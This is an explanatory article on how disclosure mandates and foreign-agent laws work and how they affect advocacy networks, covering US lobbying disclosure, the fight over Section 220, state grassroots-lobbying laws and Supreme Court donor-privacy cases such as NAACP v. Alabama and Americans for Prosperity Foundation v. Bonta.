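# Disclosure mandates and foreign-agent laws used against advocacy networks

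## How disclosure and foreign-agent laws work

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report funders, spending or activities to the state or the public. The most familiar example is the lobbying register, in which people paid to press legislators for or against a bill must name their clients and fees. A foreign-agent law makes people or groups register, and often label themselves, because of a tie to a foreign government, funder or other party. The United States passed the best-known one, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), in 1938. Australia, Britain and Canada have adopted registers of foreign influence since 2018. Russia passed a foreign-agent law in 2012, and Nicaragua, Kyrgyzstan and Georgia later passed laws that critics regard as tools for suppressing independent groups.

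Very different governments defend these laws by arguing that the public should know who pays for advocacy. In August 2026 India's ambassador to the US, Vinay Mohan Kwatra, made a version of this argument in defense of changes to India's law on foreign contributions. According to The Pioneer's *Regulating foreign funds sovereign step; US has similar laws* (2026), Kwatra cited FARA, the Australian, Canadian and British schemes and a pending EU directive as precedents. But under the Indian law, when a nonprofit loses or surrenders its registration, its foreign contributions and whatever it built with them pass to a state authority. (Kwatra said the new bill would return them to any group that regained its registration.) Lobbying registers carry no such consequence. Since the same argument supports both kinds of law, telling them apart requires looking at their provisions.

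### The parts of a disclosure law

*Foreign Influence Registration Laws and Civil Society* (Robinson, 2024) compares more than twenty such laws and bills. It was written for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends the legal freedom of nonprofits. Readers can use the comparison to break down any of these laws in the same way.

Disclosure and foreign-agent laws usually apply to a group that has a foreign tie and engages in a specified activity. Australia's 2018 act, for example, covers a person who acts on behalf of a foreign government or political party and does something like lobby members of parliament. Some laws require only the tie, while others define the activity so loosely that they exclude little. Robinson gives the example of a report offering a government options for better healthcare, which can count as "political activity" under several of these broader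 laws.

A threshold exempts groups with little foreign funding. Legislators can set it as a sum or as a share of income, which affects which groups must register. Hungary's 2017 law set it at about 23,500 euros a year, and Georgia's 2024 law at 20 percent of income. An association with a budget of a million euros and one foreign grant of 30,000 would have had to register in Hungary but not in Georgia, because the grant made up only 3 percent of its income. A village group with an income of 40,000 euros, 10,000 of it from abroad, would have had to register in Georgia but not in Hungary. Russia's 2012 law had no threshold.

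The duties these laws impose vary in strictness. The mildest is a duty to report, which requires a group to file accounts or a description of its activities periodically. The Council of Europe distinguishes this routine reporting from duties to disclose specific information, such as the names of donors or members. A duty to register puts the group on a list, which is often public. A duty to label requires it to print set words, such as "foreign agent", on its publications. The strictest duty is to seek permission before receiving funding, as China, India, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Uzbekistan require.

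The effect of these laws also depends on who enforces them and how. In the US, a unit within the Department of Justice's counterintelligence section administers FARA. Kyrgyzstan's 2024 law lets the justice ministry inspect nonprofits without notice and suspend them for up to six months at its own discretion. Penalties range from modest fines to prison or the group's dissolution. The laws and the EU proposal below, all from Robinson's comparison, combine these elements in many different ways.

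| Law or proposal | Trigger and threshold | Main duties | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2016 | Half of a nonprofit's budget comes from foreign governments | Register, label | Fine of 29,000 shekels |
| Kazakhstan, 2016 | Foreign money above a set sum, for work such as gathering and spreading information | Report, label | Fine of about $8,000 |
| Australia, 2018 | Lobbying or political communication on behalf of a foreign government or party | Register | Five years in prison |
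| Nicaragua, 2021 | Any foreign money, or work under foreign instruction | Register as "foreign agent", stay out of domestic and foreign policy | Fine of $500,000, loss of legal personality |
| EU proposal, 2023 | Representing the interests of a non-EU government as a service | Register, keep records, report | Fine of 1 percent of annual budget or turnover |

The severity of a law's penalties is a poor guide to how much it endangers nonprofits. Australia's act carries prison terms and Israel's law only a fine, but the Australian act covers almost no charities with foreign donors because it has a different kind of trigger.

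### Money triggers and agency triggers

A law with a money trigger applies to anyone who receives foreign funds, while one with an agency trigger applies only to those who act at the order or request of a foreign party, or under its direction or control. Suppose a Swiss foundation gives a nonprofit in another country a general grant, and the nonprofit later publishes a report on prisons that the foundation never asked for and never saw. The nonprofit would be covered under a money trigger but not under an agency trigger. Now suppose a volunteer lobbies ministers because a foreign embassy asked for it. A money trigger would not cover the volunteer, who took no money, even though this case is much closer to what most people mean by foreign influence.

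Robinson's objection to money triggers follows from the first example. Nonprofits have several funders and still decide for themselves what to do, so a law that treats a grantee as its funder's agent misdescribes the relationship. The human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR) relies on much the same distinction in its *Note on Legislative Initiatives on Transparency and Regulation of Associations* (2023), written after Georgia's first attempts at such a law. ODIHR concluded that the American and Australian acts differ too much in purpose and scope from laws aimed at foreign-funded associations to serve as precedents for them.

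Agency is harder to prove than a payment, which appears on a bank statement. It has to be pieced together from contracts, reporting lines, payments and emails, the indicators listed in Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules*, a law firm's website on FARA. The word "request" in the statute is especially broad. Covington's *FARA* (2026), another law firm's guide, warns that the statute, read literally, could reach advocacy groups, charities, think tanks and universities. An agency trigger is therefore narrower than a money trigger, but a group may find it harder to know whether it is covered. Russia's current law, from 2022, goes beyond both kinds of trigger by allowing the authorities to list a person whom they consider to be under foreign "influence".

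### The case for disclosure

People reasonably judge a message partly by its source. A study that finds a pesticide harmless is less convincing once readers learn that the manufacturer paid for it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to legislators in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), when it upheld a federal lobbying law after narrowing it to direct contact with Congress. The majority said that members of Congress cannot trace every pressure on them and, without help, may mistake a special interest for the public good. Congress was therefore entitled to ask "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". Even Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors that campaigns against disclosure mandates, grants in *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* that the argument has intuitive appeal when it comes to voters.

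Without a mandate, much of this information stays private. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025) cites a count in which 18 of the 50 leading American think tanks revealed nothing about their funders. On the day of the Quincy Institute's webinar *A New Era of Foreign Lobbying Transparency* (2024), filings required by FARA showed 2,300 registered agents working for 730 foreign principals from 150 countries.

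States also run covert influence campaigns. Holtzman Vogel's *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement* reports that the musician Pras Michel received 14 years in prison in November 2025 on charges that included acting as an unregistered agent in influence campaigns tied to Chinese government interests. Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, agreed to plead guilty under a separate criminal statute to acting at the direction of people connected to the Chinese government. An article on Mondaq about Wang's case describes a website that posed as local news for Chinese Americans and hid the Chinese state origin of its material. Its readers therefore could not know to discount that material. Even Philanthropy Roundtable (2026) holds that Americans are entitled to know about influence by foreign states.

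Deterrence is the last part of the case. The Congress that passed FARA hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage propaganda, and an official who expects a payment to appear in a public file has a reason to refuse it. This part is weaker than the others because, as Robinson points out, a person who already breaks the law on bribery or election interference is unlikely to disclose it. A registration requirement does create a second offense, failure to register, which prosecutors can charge when they cannot prove the bribe.

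### The case against

People who want to punish a donor can use the same public file. After California's 2008 vote on Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage, opponents found a theater's director, Scott Eckern, on the list of the measure's donors and called for a boycott of the theater, and he resigned. The Federalist Society article that recounts this also cites a lawsuit in which supporters of the measure reported death threats. It is less clear how often fear of such treatment stops people from giving. Public Affairs Council's *Does Public Disclosure Chill Campaign Contributions?* reports a study of 175,000 contributions to state campaigns between 2000 and 2008, which compared 14 states that had tightened their rules with five that had not. Its results ran against the idea of a chilling effect, in which people give or speak less because they fear the consequences. But most donors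 to a candidate for governor are not supporting an unpopular cause, and donors who are may well behave differently.

A separate complaint is that these laws stigmatize groups by what they imply about them. In 2019, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, told states not to impose negative labels on foreign-funded associations. Human Rights House Foundation's *Why is the Venice Commission study on NGO funding so important?* quotes the passage. Compliance also burdens groups, and extra audits and filings weigh most on small ones. ODIHR objects that foreign-agent laws generally impose these requirements regardless of a group's size. A Ukrainian bill of 2020, later withdrawn, would have made senior staff take a polygraph test.

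Selective enforcement may be the most serious problem, since a vague law lets officials choose their targets. In testimony to Congress, Robinson (2022) recalled the FARA prosecution of the Black scholar W. E. B. Du Bois for distributing anti-war literature from a French nonprofit. The charges failed, but his reputation did not recover in his lifetime. A presidential memorandum of September 2025 has again made nonprofits a priority for FARA enforcement, including those with close ties to foreign foundations, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *FARA Enforcement Update*.

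Some mandates are defensible despite these objections. Robinson (2020), in *"Foreign Agents" in an Interconnected World*, argues that the case for disclosure is strongest when someone clearly acts under the direction or control of a foreign government or party and the activity is lobbying or electioneering. ODIHR applies a stricter test to restrictions on associations. It holds that transparency alone is not a legitimate reason for them and that a government must identify a concrete threat, such as money laundering, that the measure would reduce. On either view, disclosure is harder to justify when a law covers private foundations rather than governments, or general public debate rather than lobbying.

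### Why advocacy networks are exposed

American nonprofits fall into categories named after paragraphs of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) group is a charity in the broad sense, which includes research institutes and many think tanks. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, it must stay out of election campaigns, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work. A 501(c)(4), or social-welfare group, may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction, so a movement often has one of each. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) that usually holds the money of one person, family or company and mainly makes grants to other groups. In regranting, a donor or foundation gives a large sum to an intermediary, which chooses the final recipients and passes the money on in smaller grants.

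These arrangements save effort but concentrate risk. If one foundation supports a regranting organization that supports ten groups, the foundation's name links all ten, including groups that have never dealt with it. A critic who discredits the foundation can then use that link against every organization its money reaches. Private foundations list their grants in public tax returns, so outsiders can often trace these links without any new law. Kapper (2026) reported in *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left's Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* that in August 2026 the group Americans for Public Trust urged all 50 governors to use its new database, which traces more than $5 billion from foreign governments, individuals and charities to US nonprofits.

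Some evidence suggests that audiences judge a group by its funders. In a Brazilian survey for Freedom House's *Credibility of Human Rights Organizations* (2024), the source of funding accounted for 38 percent of people's preference between organizations, against 22 percent for the mission statement and 10 percent for recent activity. *Geopolitical Earmarking*, a study of 1,106 LGBTQ+ organizations in 138 countries, describes how groups distinguish between otherwise similar grants by where the donor comes from, because a donor's reputation crosses borders with the money. Groups with few funders are more exposed, since a group with thirty donors can drop one who becomes a liability, while a group with two might have to close. A single foreign grant can also put a group with few funders over a percentage threshold.

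### Exposure, labeling and loss of funding

Three harms recur in the cases, and they need separate treatment because a law can cause any one of them without the others.

Exposure means that the name of a donor, member or funder becomes known and other people act on it. The state only has to publish the name. Politicians seem to take the danger seriously even when the gifts are small. Researchers had to abandon an experiment testing whether donors mind publicity because candidates for Congress in 2012 were afraid to tell potential donors that their details would go online. *Disclosing disclosure* (2014) treats that refusal as indirect evidence that privacy worries deter donors, though the refusal shows what candidates believed, not what donors would have done.

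Labeling lets the state choose the words by which the public knows a group. The damage this does varies by country. In *Foreign Agents?* (2024), Efrat and Yair report a survey experiment in Israel in which people saw foreign-funded groups as slightly more threatening but were no more willing to restrict them. According to CIVICUS's *Cutting civil society's lifeline*, two prominent Israeli groups, Breaking the Silence and B'Tselem, were able to mock the label in their own publications. Mockery offers much less protection where officials and state media repeatedly use "foreign agent" as a synonym for spy.

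Groups can lose funding because they limit what they accept or because donors withdraw. The same two Israeli groups kept their income from foreign states just under the legal threshold, and many Russian groups gave up foreign money altogether to avoid registration. In *Navigating Hostility*, Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) presented likely American donors with nonprofits abroad that differed in several respects, including how the local government treated them. Learning that the government criticized or legally restricted nonprofits made people less inclined to give. International nonprofits have often turned to private donors when they lost official aid, so government hostility that cuts off this aid can also reduce the private donations that would replace it.

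## Disclosure of grassroots lobbying in the United States

Grassroots lobbying means urging members of the public to contact officials about a law, rather than contacting them directly. It can be a church newsletter asking readers to write to their senator, or a professional campaign with advertising, phone banks and operators who connect callers to a congressional office. Critics call a campaign "astroturf", after the artificial grass, when a paying sponsor makes it look like a spontaneous movement. Federal law requires lobbyists who contact officials to disclose their clients and fees, but it requires almost no disclosure from firms paid to generate calls and letters.

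### What the federal register covers

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) defines a lobbyist by contact with officials. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), issued by the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, describes a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one "lobbying contact" with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A lobbying firm must register once a client pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter for lobbying. An organization with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Both then file quarterly reports. Research and planning count as lobbying only when they support contacts with officials.

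*Grassroots Lobbying*, a legal analysis the Congressional Research Service wrote for Congress in 2008, explains that grassroots lobbying never triggers registration by itself, however much it costs. A trade association could spend $3 million in a month on television advertisements that give the Senate's phone number and have nothing to file if nobody on its payroll contacts an official. A small nonprofit, however, would have to register if its policy director spent 25 percent of the working week on a bill, emailed two Senate offices about it and ran up $17,000 in lobbying costs in a quarter.

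Organizations that do register may leave their grassroots spending out of their reports, so the published totals understate spending on advocacy. Federal lobbying revenue passed $5 billion in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026), and that sum largely omits paid grassroots mobilization, social media influencers, polling and public relations.

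### *United States v. Harriss* and the 1946 act

Congress originally meant to cover grassroots lobbying campaigns. The LDA's predecessor, a 1946 act, applied to anyone who raised money to influence legislation "directly or indirectly". The committee reports on the bill listed people who never visited the Capitol but stirred up letters and telegrams from around the country as one of its main targets.

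The defendants in *Harriss* (1954) were a Texas corporation called the National Farm Committee and three men, one of them Georgia's commissioner of agriculture. Prosecutors had charged them with failing to register or report their finances under the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act. The defendants wanted laws that would raise the price of farm commodities. They allegedly paid people to speak to members of Congress and spent money persuading interested groups to write letters. The trial court dismissed the charges because it considered the whole act unconstitutional.

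The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act by reading it narrowly. A criminal law must give fair notice of what it forbids, and "indirectly" influencing legislation could describe almost any political speech. The majority therefore held that the act applied only if three conditions were met. The person must have received contributions, one of the main purposes of the person or the contributions must have been to influence legislation, and the intended method must have been direct communication with members of Congress. Justice William Douglas objected in dissent that the words "direct communication with Congress" appeared nowhere in the act. Justice Robert Jackson, also dissenting, thought the majority had produced a law "not much like any Act passed by Congress".

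The *Harriss* opinion is less clear about grassroots campaigns than its narrow test suggests. The majority included pressure "through an artificially stimulated letter campaign" among the direct pressures that Congress wanted disclosed. The Congressional Research Service infers from this phrase that Congress could require disclosure of paid campaigns that ask people to contact their representatives, provided the law left out groups that merely discuss policy. Even Douglas did not rule out disclosure of hidden sponsors who have others approach Congress for them. *Harriss* thus narrowed one statute but did not rule out disclosure requirements for all grassroots lobbying. Paid campaigns are left off the federal lobbying register today because Congress wrote a contact test into the LDA and has declined to extend it.

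### The fight over Section 220

In 2006, the Senate voted to extend disclosure requirements to grassroots lobbying as part of a lobbying bill that passed 90 to 8, as Senator Joseph Lieberman recalled in the Congressional Record (2007) for January 18. That bill never became law. The provision returned in January 2007, when the Senate debated an ethics bill after the scandal over the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. A Senate investigation had found several front groups. Madia (2007), in *Misinformation Campaign Defeats Grassroots Lobbying Disclosure in Senate*, quotes Senator John McCain's description of a sham think tank in a Delaware beach town and of "phony Christian grassroots organizations" that consisted of a box of cell phones in a desk drawer.

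Section 220 of the 2007 bill would have made registered lobbyists report what they spent on "paid efforts to stimulate grassroots lobbying". It would also have made outside firms register if they received or spent $25,000 or more in a quarter on such campaigns for clients. According to Senator Carl Levin, who helped draft it, lobbyists could have reported good-faith estimates rounded to the nearest $20,000. The section exempted messages to an organization's own members and campaigns aimed at fewer than 500 people.

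Opponents said the text reached much further than its sponsors claimed. The National Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, gave the most detailed reading in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2007) for January 17. The section removed grassroots spending from the LDA's minimum-spending exemption, so an employee who had contacted Congress twice and spent a fifth of their working time mobilizing the public might have had to register over a single dollar of such spending. The definition of a "grassroots lobbying firm" also covered any "person or entity" with a client, and the LDA already treated an organization with its own lobbyist as a client. On this reading, an activist whose group bought one full-page newspaper advertisement could have become a firm. A mailing house that charged fifteen local groups $2,000 each would have passed the $25,000 threshold and had to report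 on all fifteen.

The sponsors rejected this reading, and the Congressional Research Service concluded in 2008 that a group doing only grassroots work on its own behalf, through its own staff, would not have had to register. But Madia, whose organization OMB Watch supported the section, acknowledged that the service had earlier read the spending exemption much as the opponents did. Senator Dianne Feinstein, defending the section on the floor, conceded that it "could be more clearly written". The Senate had also voted days before to increase the maximum civil fine from $50,000 to $200,000, which raised the stakes of a misreading.

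The Washington Times (2007) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the League of Conservation Voters opposed the section alongside National Right to Life and Focus on the Family. Most organized opposition came from the right, however. More than 40 groups signed a joint letter against the section, and nearly all were conservative, including the Family Research Council, the National Rifle Association and Americans for Tax Reform. Liberal groups were divided, and the Alliance for Justice and OMB Watch supported the section. The ACLU objected that sponsors had produced no record of corruption that would justify the burden. It also feared that its action alerts would count as paid lobbying, since many of the activists on its mailing list were not dues-paying members.

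Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, who moved to strike the section, argued that Congress needed no protection from astroturf. He said staff could recognize a manufactured campaign "in about 3 nanoseconds" because the letters were identical, and that one office where he had worked threw such mail away unread. But staff who can tell from identical letters that a campaign was organized still can't tell from them who paid for it. Feinstein gave the example of an oil company that hires a group whose name suggests support for alternative fuels.

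On January 18 the Senate voted 55 to 43 for Bennett's amendment to strike the grassroots lobbying rule. All 48 Republicans who voted and seven Democrats supported it, according to the roll call in that day's Congressional Record. McCain had proposed a similar rule in 2005, but he voted for the amendment because he feared the rule would burden small citizen groups. The ethics law that Congress enacted that September contained no grassroots provision. In April 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Congress had shown little interest in revising the law, even as lobbyists made more use of the methods it does not cover.

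### State laws and the courts

*Mowing Down the Grassroots* (Milyo, 2010) counted 36 states whose lobbying laws could apply to grassroots lobbying. Of these, 22 mentioned it explicitly, and the others used broader wording. *The Regulation of Grassroots Lobbying* (Maurer, 2010) gives the examples of Florida and New York, which regulate attempts to "influence legislation".

State and local thresholds are often far below the $25,000 a quarter in Section 220. In 2013 Washington State required registration from anyone who raised or spent $500 in 30 days or $1,000 in 90 days on a grassroots lobbying campaign, according to Political Law Briefing's *State Grassroots Lobbying* (2013). A new Denver ordinance requires anyone who spends more than $5,000 on grassroots lobbying in a calendar year to register within ten days, according to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications (August 2026).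 One state's rules set the threshold at $2,000 and count staff salaries toward it (State and Federal Communications, September 2026). An organizer earning $50,000 a year would reach that figure in about two weeks of full-time campaigning.

Courts have mostly upheld these laws. In *Young Americans for Freedom v. Gorton* (1974), Washington's supreme court reasoned that without a grassroots provision, sponsors could avoid disclosure by lobbying indirectly. It also read the law as not requiring a group to hand over its list of members and contributors. A federal court upheld New York's statute in 1982, reading it not to cover general discussion of public issues.

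The leading federal appeals case is *Minnesota State Ethical Practices Board v. National Rifle Association* (1985). The association had sent letters and mailgrams to its roughly 54,000 members in Minnesota, urging them to contact their legislators about a bill. The Eighth Circuit held that the state could require registration and reports even though the messages went only to the association's members. Section 220 would have exempted such messages. In *Florida League of Professional Lobbyists v. Meggs* (1996), the Eleventh Circuit also allowed Florida to make lobbyists report spending on indirect lobbying.

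A later challenge to Washington's law left the constitutional question open. Two small groups, Conservative Enthusiasts and Many Cultures, One Message, sued in 2010, and the trial court upheld the law. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit held that the groups lacked standing because they had not shown an injury that would let a court hear the case. It then set aside the ruling that the law was constitutional (Election Law Blog, 2013), so another group could bring the same challenge. The rulings that favor disclosure all predate 2021, when the Supreme Court tightened its test for compelled disclosure. Even under the older test, a group could seek an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure would expose its supporters to threats or harassment.

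### Burden and deception

The best-known case against the state laws is a study by Milyo, an economist at the University of Missouri, who surveyed the states' lobbying statutes and their penalties. The maximum criminal penalty was four years in jail in New York, the same as for arson, and 20 years in Alabama, the same as for kidnapping. Milyo concluded that the public gains little because few people look up the disclosures, and that many people avoid political activity because their personal details would become public.

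The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, published *Mowing Down the Grassroots* on April 14, 2010. Kramer (2010), in the institute's announcement of the study, said the laws reserved politics for established interests that could afford to comply. The institute's lawyers filed the suit against Washington's law the next day, according to its *Many Cultures, One Message et al. v. Clements*. The timing does not discredit the study's count of statutes, which anyone can check. But a survey of statutes shows only what the laws permit, not how many people stayed silent, and courts have read some of the laws more narrowly than their wording suggests. Milyo relied on earlier research for the claim that people stayed silent, while the study of state campaign contributions reported by the Public Affairs Council suggests otherwise. But organizing a campaign takes more paperwork than writing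 a check, so the laws could still burden organizers.

Supporters of disclosure reply that astroturf campaigns mislead officials and voters. The front groups McCain described are good evidence that some sponsors hide for this purpose. Levin cited a Wall Street Journal estimate that sponsors spent $790 million on grassroots lobbying over two years in the 1990s, so a law could cover much of this spending while exempting a group that spends $500 on leaflets. The case for a threshold of $25,000 a quarter is therefore much stronger than the case for Washington's low one.

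### What charities must report

Charities already disclose more about grassroots lobbying than companies do. Because the ban on "substantial" lobbying by 501(c)(3) groups is vague, Section 501(h) of the tax code lets most charities choose a spending formula instead. The limit depends on exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what the charity spends on its mission. For a charity that spends $4 million a year, the calculation is:

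| Portion of exempt-purpose spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2,500,000 | 5% | $125,000 |
| Total | | $350,000 |

At most a quarter of the charity's overall lobbying limit, or $87,500, may go to grassroots lobbying. If the charity spent $100,000 on grassroots lobbying and nothing on direct lobbying, it would exceed the grassroots limit by $12,500, even though its total spending would be far below the overall limit. It would owe a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $3,125, and could lose its tax exemption if it repeatedly exceeded the limit by large amounts. A message generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it and encourages the audience to contact legislators. A public report on the dangers of a pesticide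 would not count if it didn't encourage readers to contact legislators.

A charity that chooses the formula reports its grassroots spending and its total lobbying spending on Schedule C of its annual tax return, which is public. The schedule does not require the charity to name the bills or the donors behind the work, and the return appears months after the year ends, often too late to inform a vote. Social-welfare groups do not have to give the same breakdown, and companies file no public tax return. The Center for Lobbying in the Public Interest, which Madia quotes, supported Section 220 partly because it would have brought private companies and their lobbyists closer to the disclosure that charities already made.

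## Donor disclosure and donor privacy in the United States

Since the 1950s, American courts have ruled on when a government may demand the names of an organization's members or donors. They have usually allowed it when a group spends money on elections, and have been much more doubtful when a group only advocates.

### The NAACP's membership list

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which was campaigning against segregation in the state. Patterson complained that the NAACP, a New York corporation, had never registered as a "foreign corporation", Alabama's legal term for a company from another state. A judge ordered it to stop operating, then ordered it to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama. The NAACP offered to register and produced most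 of the records, but it refused to name ordinary members. The judge held it in contempt and fined it $100,000.

In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NAACP against Alabama's demand for its members' names. The NAACP presented evidence, which Alabama did not dispute, that members whose names had come out in the past had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. The Court held that the demand restricted freedom of association because people who expect reprisals will leave a group or never join it. The demand had this effect even though Alabama had not banned anyone from joining and the reprisals would come mostly from private citizens. The state therefore needed a strong reason for wanting the names, and it had none because a list of members would not help a judge decide whether the association should have registered. Chief Justice John Roberts later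 called the demand part of an effort to oust the NAACP from the state, as quoted in UC Law SF's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down California's Charitable Donors Disclosure Law* (2021).

In *Bryant v. Zimmerman* (1928), the Supreme Court let New York demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists. In 1958 the justices distinguished that case by citing the Klan's record of violence and its refusal to give the state any information at all.

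Alabama's courts kept the order against the NAACP in force after the ruling. The association could not resume work in the state until 1964, after the dispute had reached the Supreme Court three more times.

### Disclosure in elections

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the public disclosure of political donors under the campaign finance law that Congress had strengthened after the Watergate scandal. The law required political committees to report the name, address and occupation of anyone who gave more than $100. The Court accepted that this would deter some donors, but it found the benefits important enough to justify the rule. Disclosure shows voters which interests a candidate may favor, discourages corruption, and gives investigators the records they need to enforce contribution limits.

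*Doe v. Reed* (2010) arose from a petition, signed by more than 137,000 people, to put Washington State's new domestic partnership law to a public vote. Supporters of the law planned to post the signers' names in a searchable online list, and the petition's sponsors sued to keep the names secret. The Supreme Court held, 8 to 1, that states may generally release the names of petition signers because publication helps to catch forged and mistaken signatures. It left the sponsors free to argue that their own signers were in particular danger, but a federal trial court rejected that argument in 2011.

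*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) allowed corporations to spend without limit on election advertising, but the Court also upheld, by 8 to 1, the requirement that groups identify themselves in such advertising and report certain donors. The majority expected disclosure to balance the new freedom to spend by letting voters and shareholders see who was paying for a message and react. Citizens United, the conservative group that brought the case, had disclosed its donors for years and could point to no retaliation. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from the disclosure ruling, citing the harassment of donors to California's Proposition 8.

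### Exacting scrutiny and the exception for threatened groups

Courts in these cases apply a test called exacting scrutiny. As the Arizona Supreme Court summarized it in *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the government must show a "substantial relation" between the disclosure requirement and a "sufficiently important" interest. Since 2021 the government must also show that the requirement is narrowly tailored to that interest.

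Suppose a city requires any group that spends more than $50,000 on ads about a ballot measure to name everyone who gave more than $5,000 toward the ads. The city would cite voters' interest in knowing who paid for them. A court would ask whether the names serve that interest, which they plausibly do, and whether the city collects many more names than it needs. If the rule also covered people who had given $20 to the same group's food bank, the court would probably strike it down.

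A law can pass this test and still be unconstitutional when a government applies it to a particular group. Under *Buckley*, a group is exempt if it can show a "reasonable probability" of threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private citizens. A new organization with no history of its own can use evidence about people or groups with similar views. The Congressional Research Service describes the required burden as comparable to the NAACP's.

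The Socialist Workers Party, which had about 60 members in Ohio, met this standard in *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982). The party presented evidence of hate mail, destruction of members' property and shots fired at one of its offices, and 22 members across the country had lost their jobs within a year because of their membership. The FBI had also spied on the party for decades. The Court exempted it from naming its donors or the people it paid.

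Larger movements have had much less success. Supporters of Proposition 8 sought the same exemption in the lawsuit in which they reported death threats. A federal trial court refused in 2011 because the exemption protects small groups on the political margins, and their campaign had raised tens of millions of dollars and won a majority of the state's voters. The exemption is therefore weak protection for a well-funded cause, even when some of its supporters face real danger.

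### California's demand for Schedule B

Charities list their large donors on Schedule B of their federal tax return. The threshold is more than $5,000 or, in some cases, more than 2 percent of the charity's total contributions, according to Soronen's *U.S. Supreme Court Strikes Down State Charity Donor Disclosure Requirement*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives these names but does not publish them, except for private foundations. In 2020 it stopped requiring the schedule from most nonprofits other than 501(c)(3) groups, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). A social-welfare group's major donors therefore no longer appear even in the confidential part of its return.

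California required charities that raised money in the state to send its attorney general a copy of Schedule B. For years it did little about those that left the form out, but in 2010 it began sending them deficiency notices. Two groups refused to comply and sued: the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the political network founded by Charles and David Koch, and the Thomas More Law Center, a conservative Christian legal group. The state said it needed donors' names to detect fraud, such as a charity overpaying a company owned by one of its donors, and that it kept the names confidential.

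The evidence at trial undermined both claims. The attorney general's charities section had conducted about 540 investigations in ten years and had used a Schedule B in only five, where it could have obtained the form by asking the charity. The foundation also found nearly 2,000 confidential schedules on the attorney general's public website, some of them the day before the trial. One of its experts could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a single digit in a web address. The trial judge concluded, in the words of Midpage's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, that the schedules were "not integral to investigations" and the state's confidentiality "unreliable". Both groups described threats against their staff or supporters.

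An appeals court ruled for California, but the Supreme Court reversed 6 to 3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). In the main opinion, Roberts accepted that preventing charity fraud is an important interest but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that interest and the demand for every charity's donor information. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration in California each year, and the state suspected very few of them of wrongdoing. Roberts wrote that a state does not have to choose the least restrictive method available, but it must show why it needs the information in light of less intrusive alternatives. The Court struck down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors had nothing to fear from disclosure. According to Soronen, only New York and Hawaii had similar rules.

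Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the challengers should have had to prove a burden on the donors whom the rule covered. Many donors are "only too happy" to see their names on the walls of the organizations they support, and Sotomayor thought it wrong to give them the protection that NAACP members had needed in Alabama. The dissent has a point about the remedy, since evidence about two controversial groups is of little use in judging the burden on donors to a symphony orchestra. But the trial record provided very strong evidence that the state hardly used the donor files and could not keep them secret, so it had little reason to collect them from anyone.

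Sotomayor also feared that the ruling would endanger other disclosure laws, including those on campaign contributions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). That has mostly not happened so far. Federal appeals courts have upheld a Rhode Island law on election advertising and a San Francisco rule that requires campaign advertisements to name the donors behind a committee's main donors. But a Wyoming gun-rights group won an exemption in 2023 because the state's rule did not make clear which donors the group had to report.

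### How donors to election advertising stay unnamed

Despite *Buckley* and *Citizens United*, donors have several ways to pay for election advertising without being named. Candidates, parties and political action committees must report their donors. A 501(c)(4) group may also buy advertising that supports or opposes candidates, as long as politics is not its main activity. Federal rules generally require it to name only people who gave to fund that advertising. A donor can avoid being named by making a general gift and letting the group decide how to spend it.

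Suppose a manufacturer gives $1 million to Group A, a social-welfare organization, for its general work. Group A gives $900,000 to Group B, and Group B gives $800,000 to a "super PAC", a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it does not coordinate with a candidate. The super PAC lawfully reports Group B as its donor. Readers of the report learn little from that name, and no public record leads them back to the manufacturer. Critics call such funds dark money.

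The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats in Congress first proposed in 2010, would close much of this gap. Under later versions, a group that spends $10,000 or more on elections would have to name everyone who gave it $10,000 or more during the election cycle, including donors whose money came through another group. A group could avoid naming donors who don't fund its campaign work by paying for that work from a separate account. The House passed the first version by 219 to 206 in June 2010. Senate Republicans blocked it twice that year, and the second vote, 59 to 39, fell one short of the 60 needed. The bill failed again in 2012 and in September 2022, when the Senate split 49 to 49.

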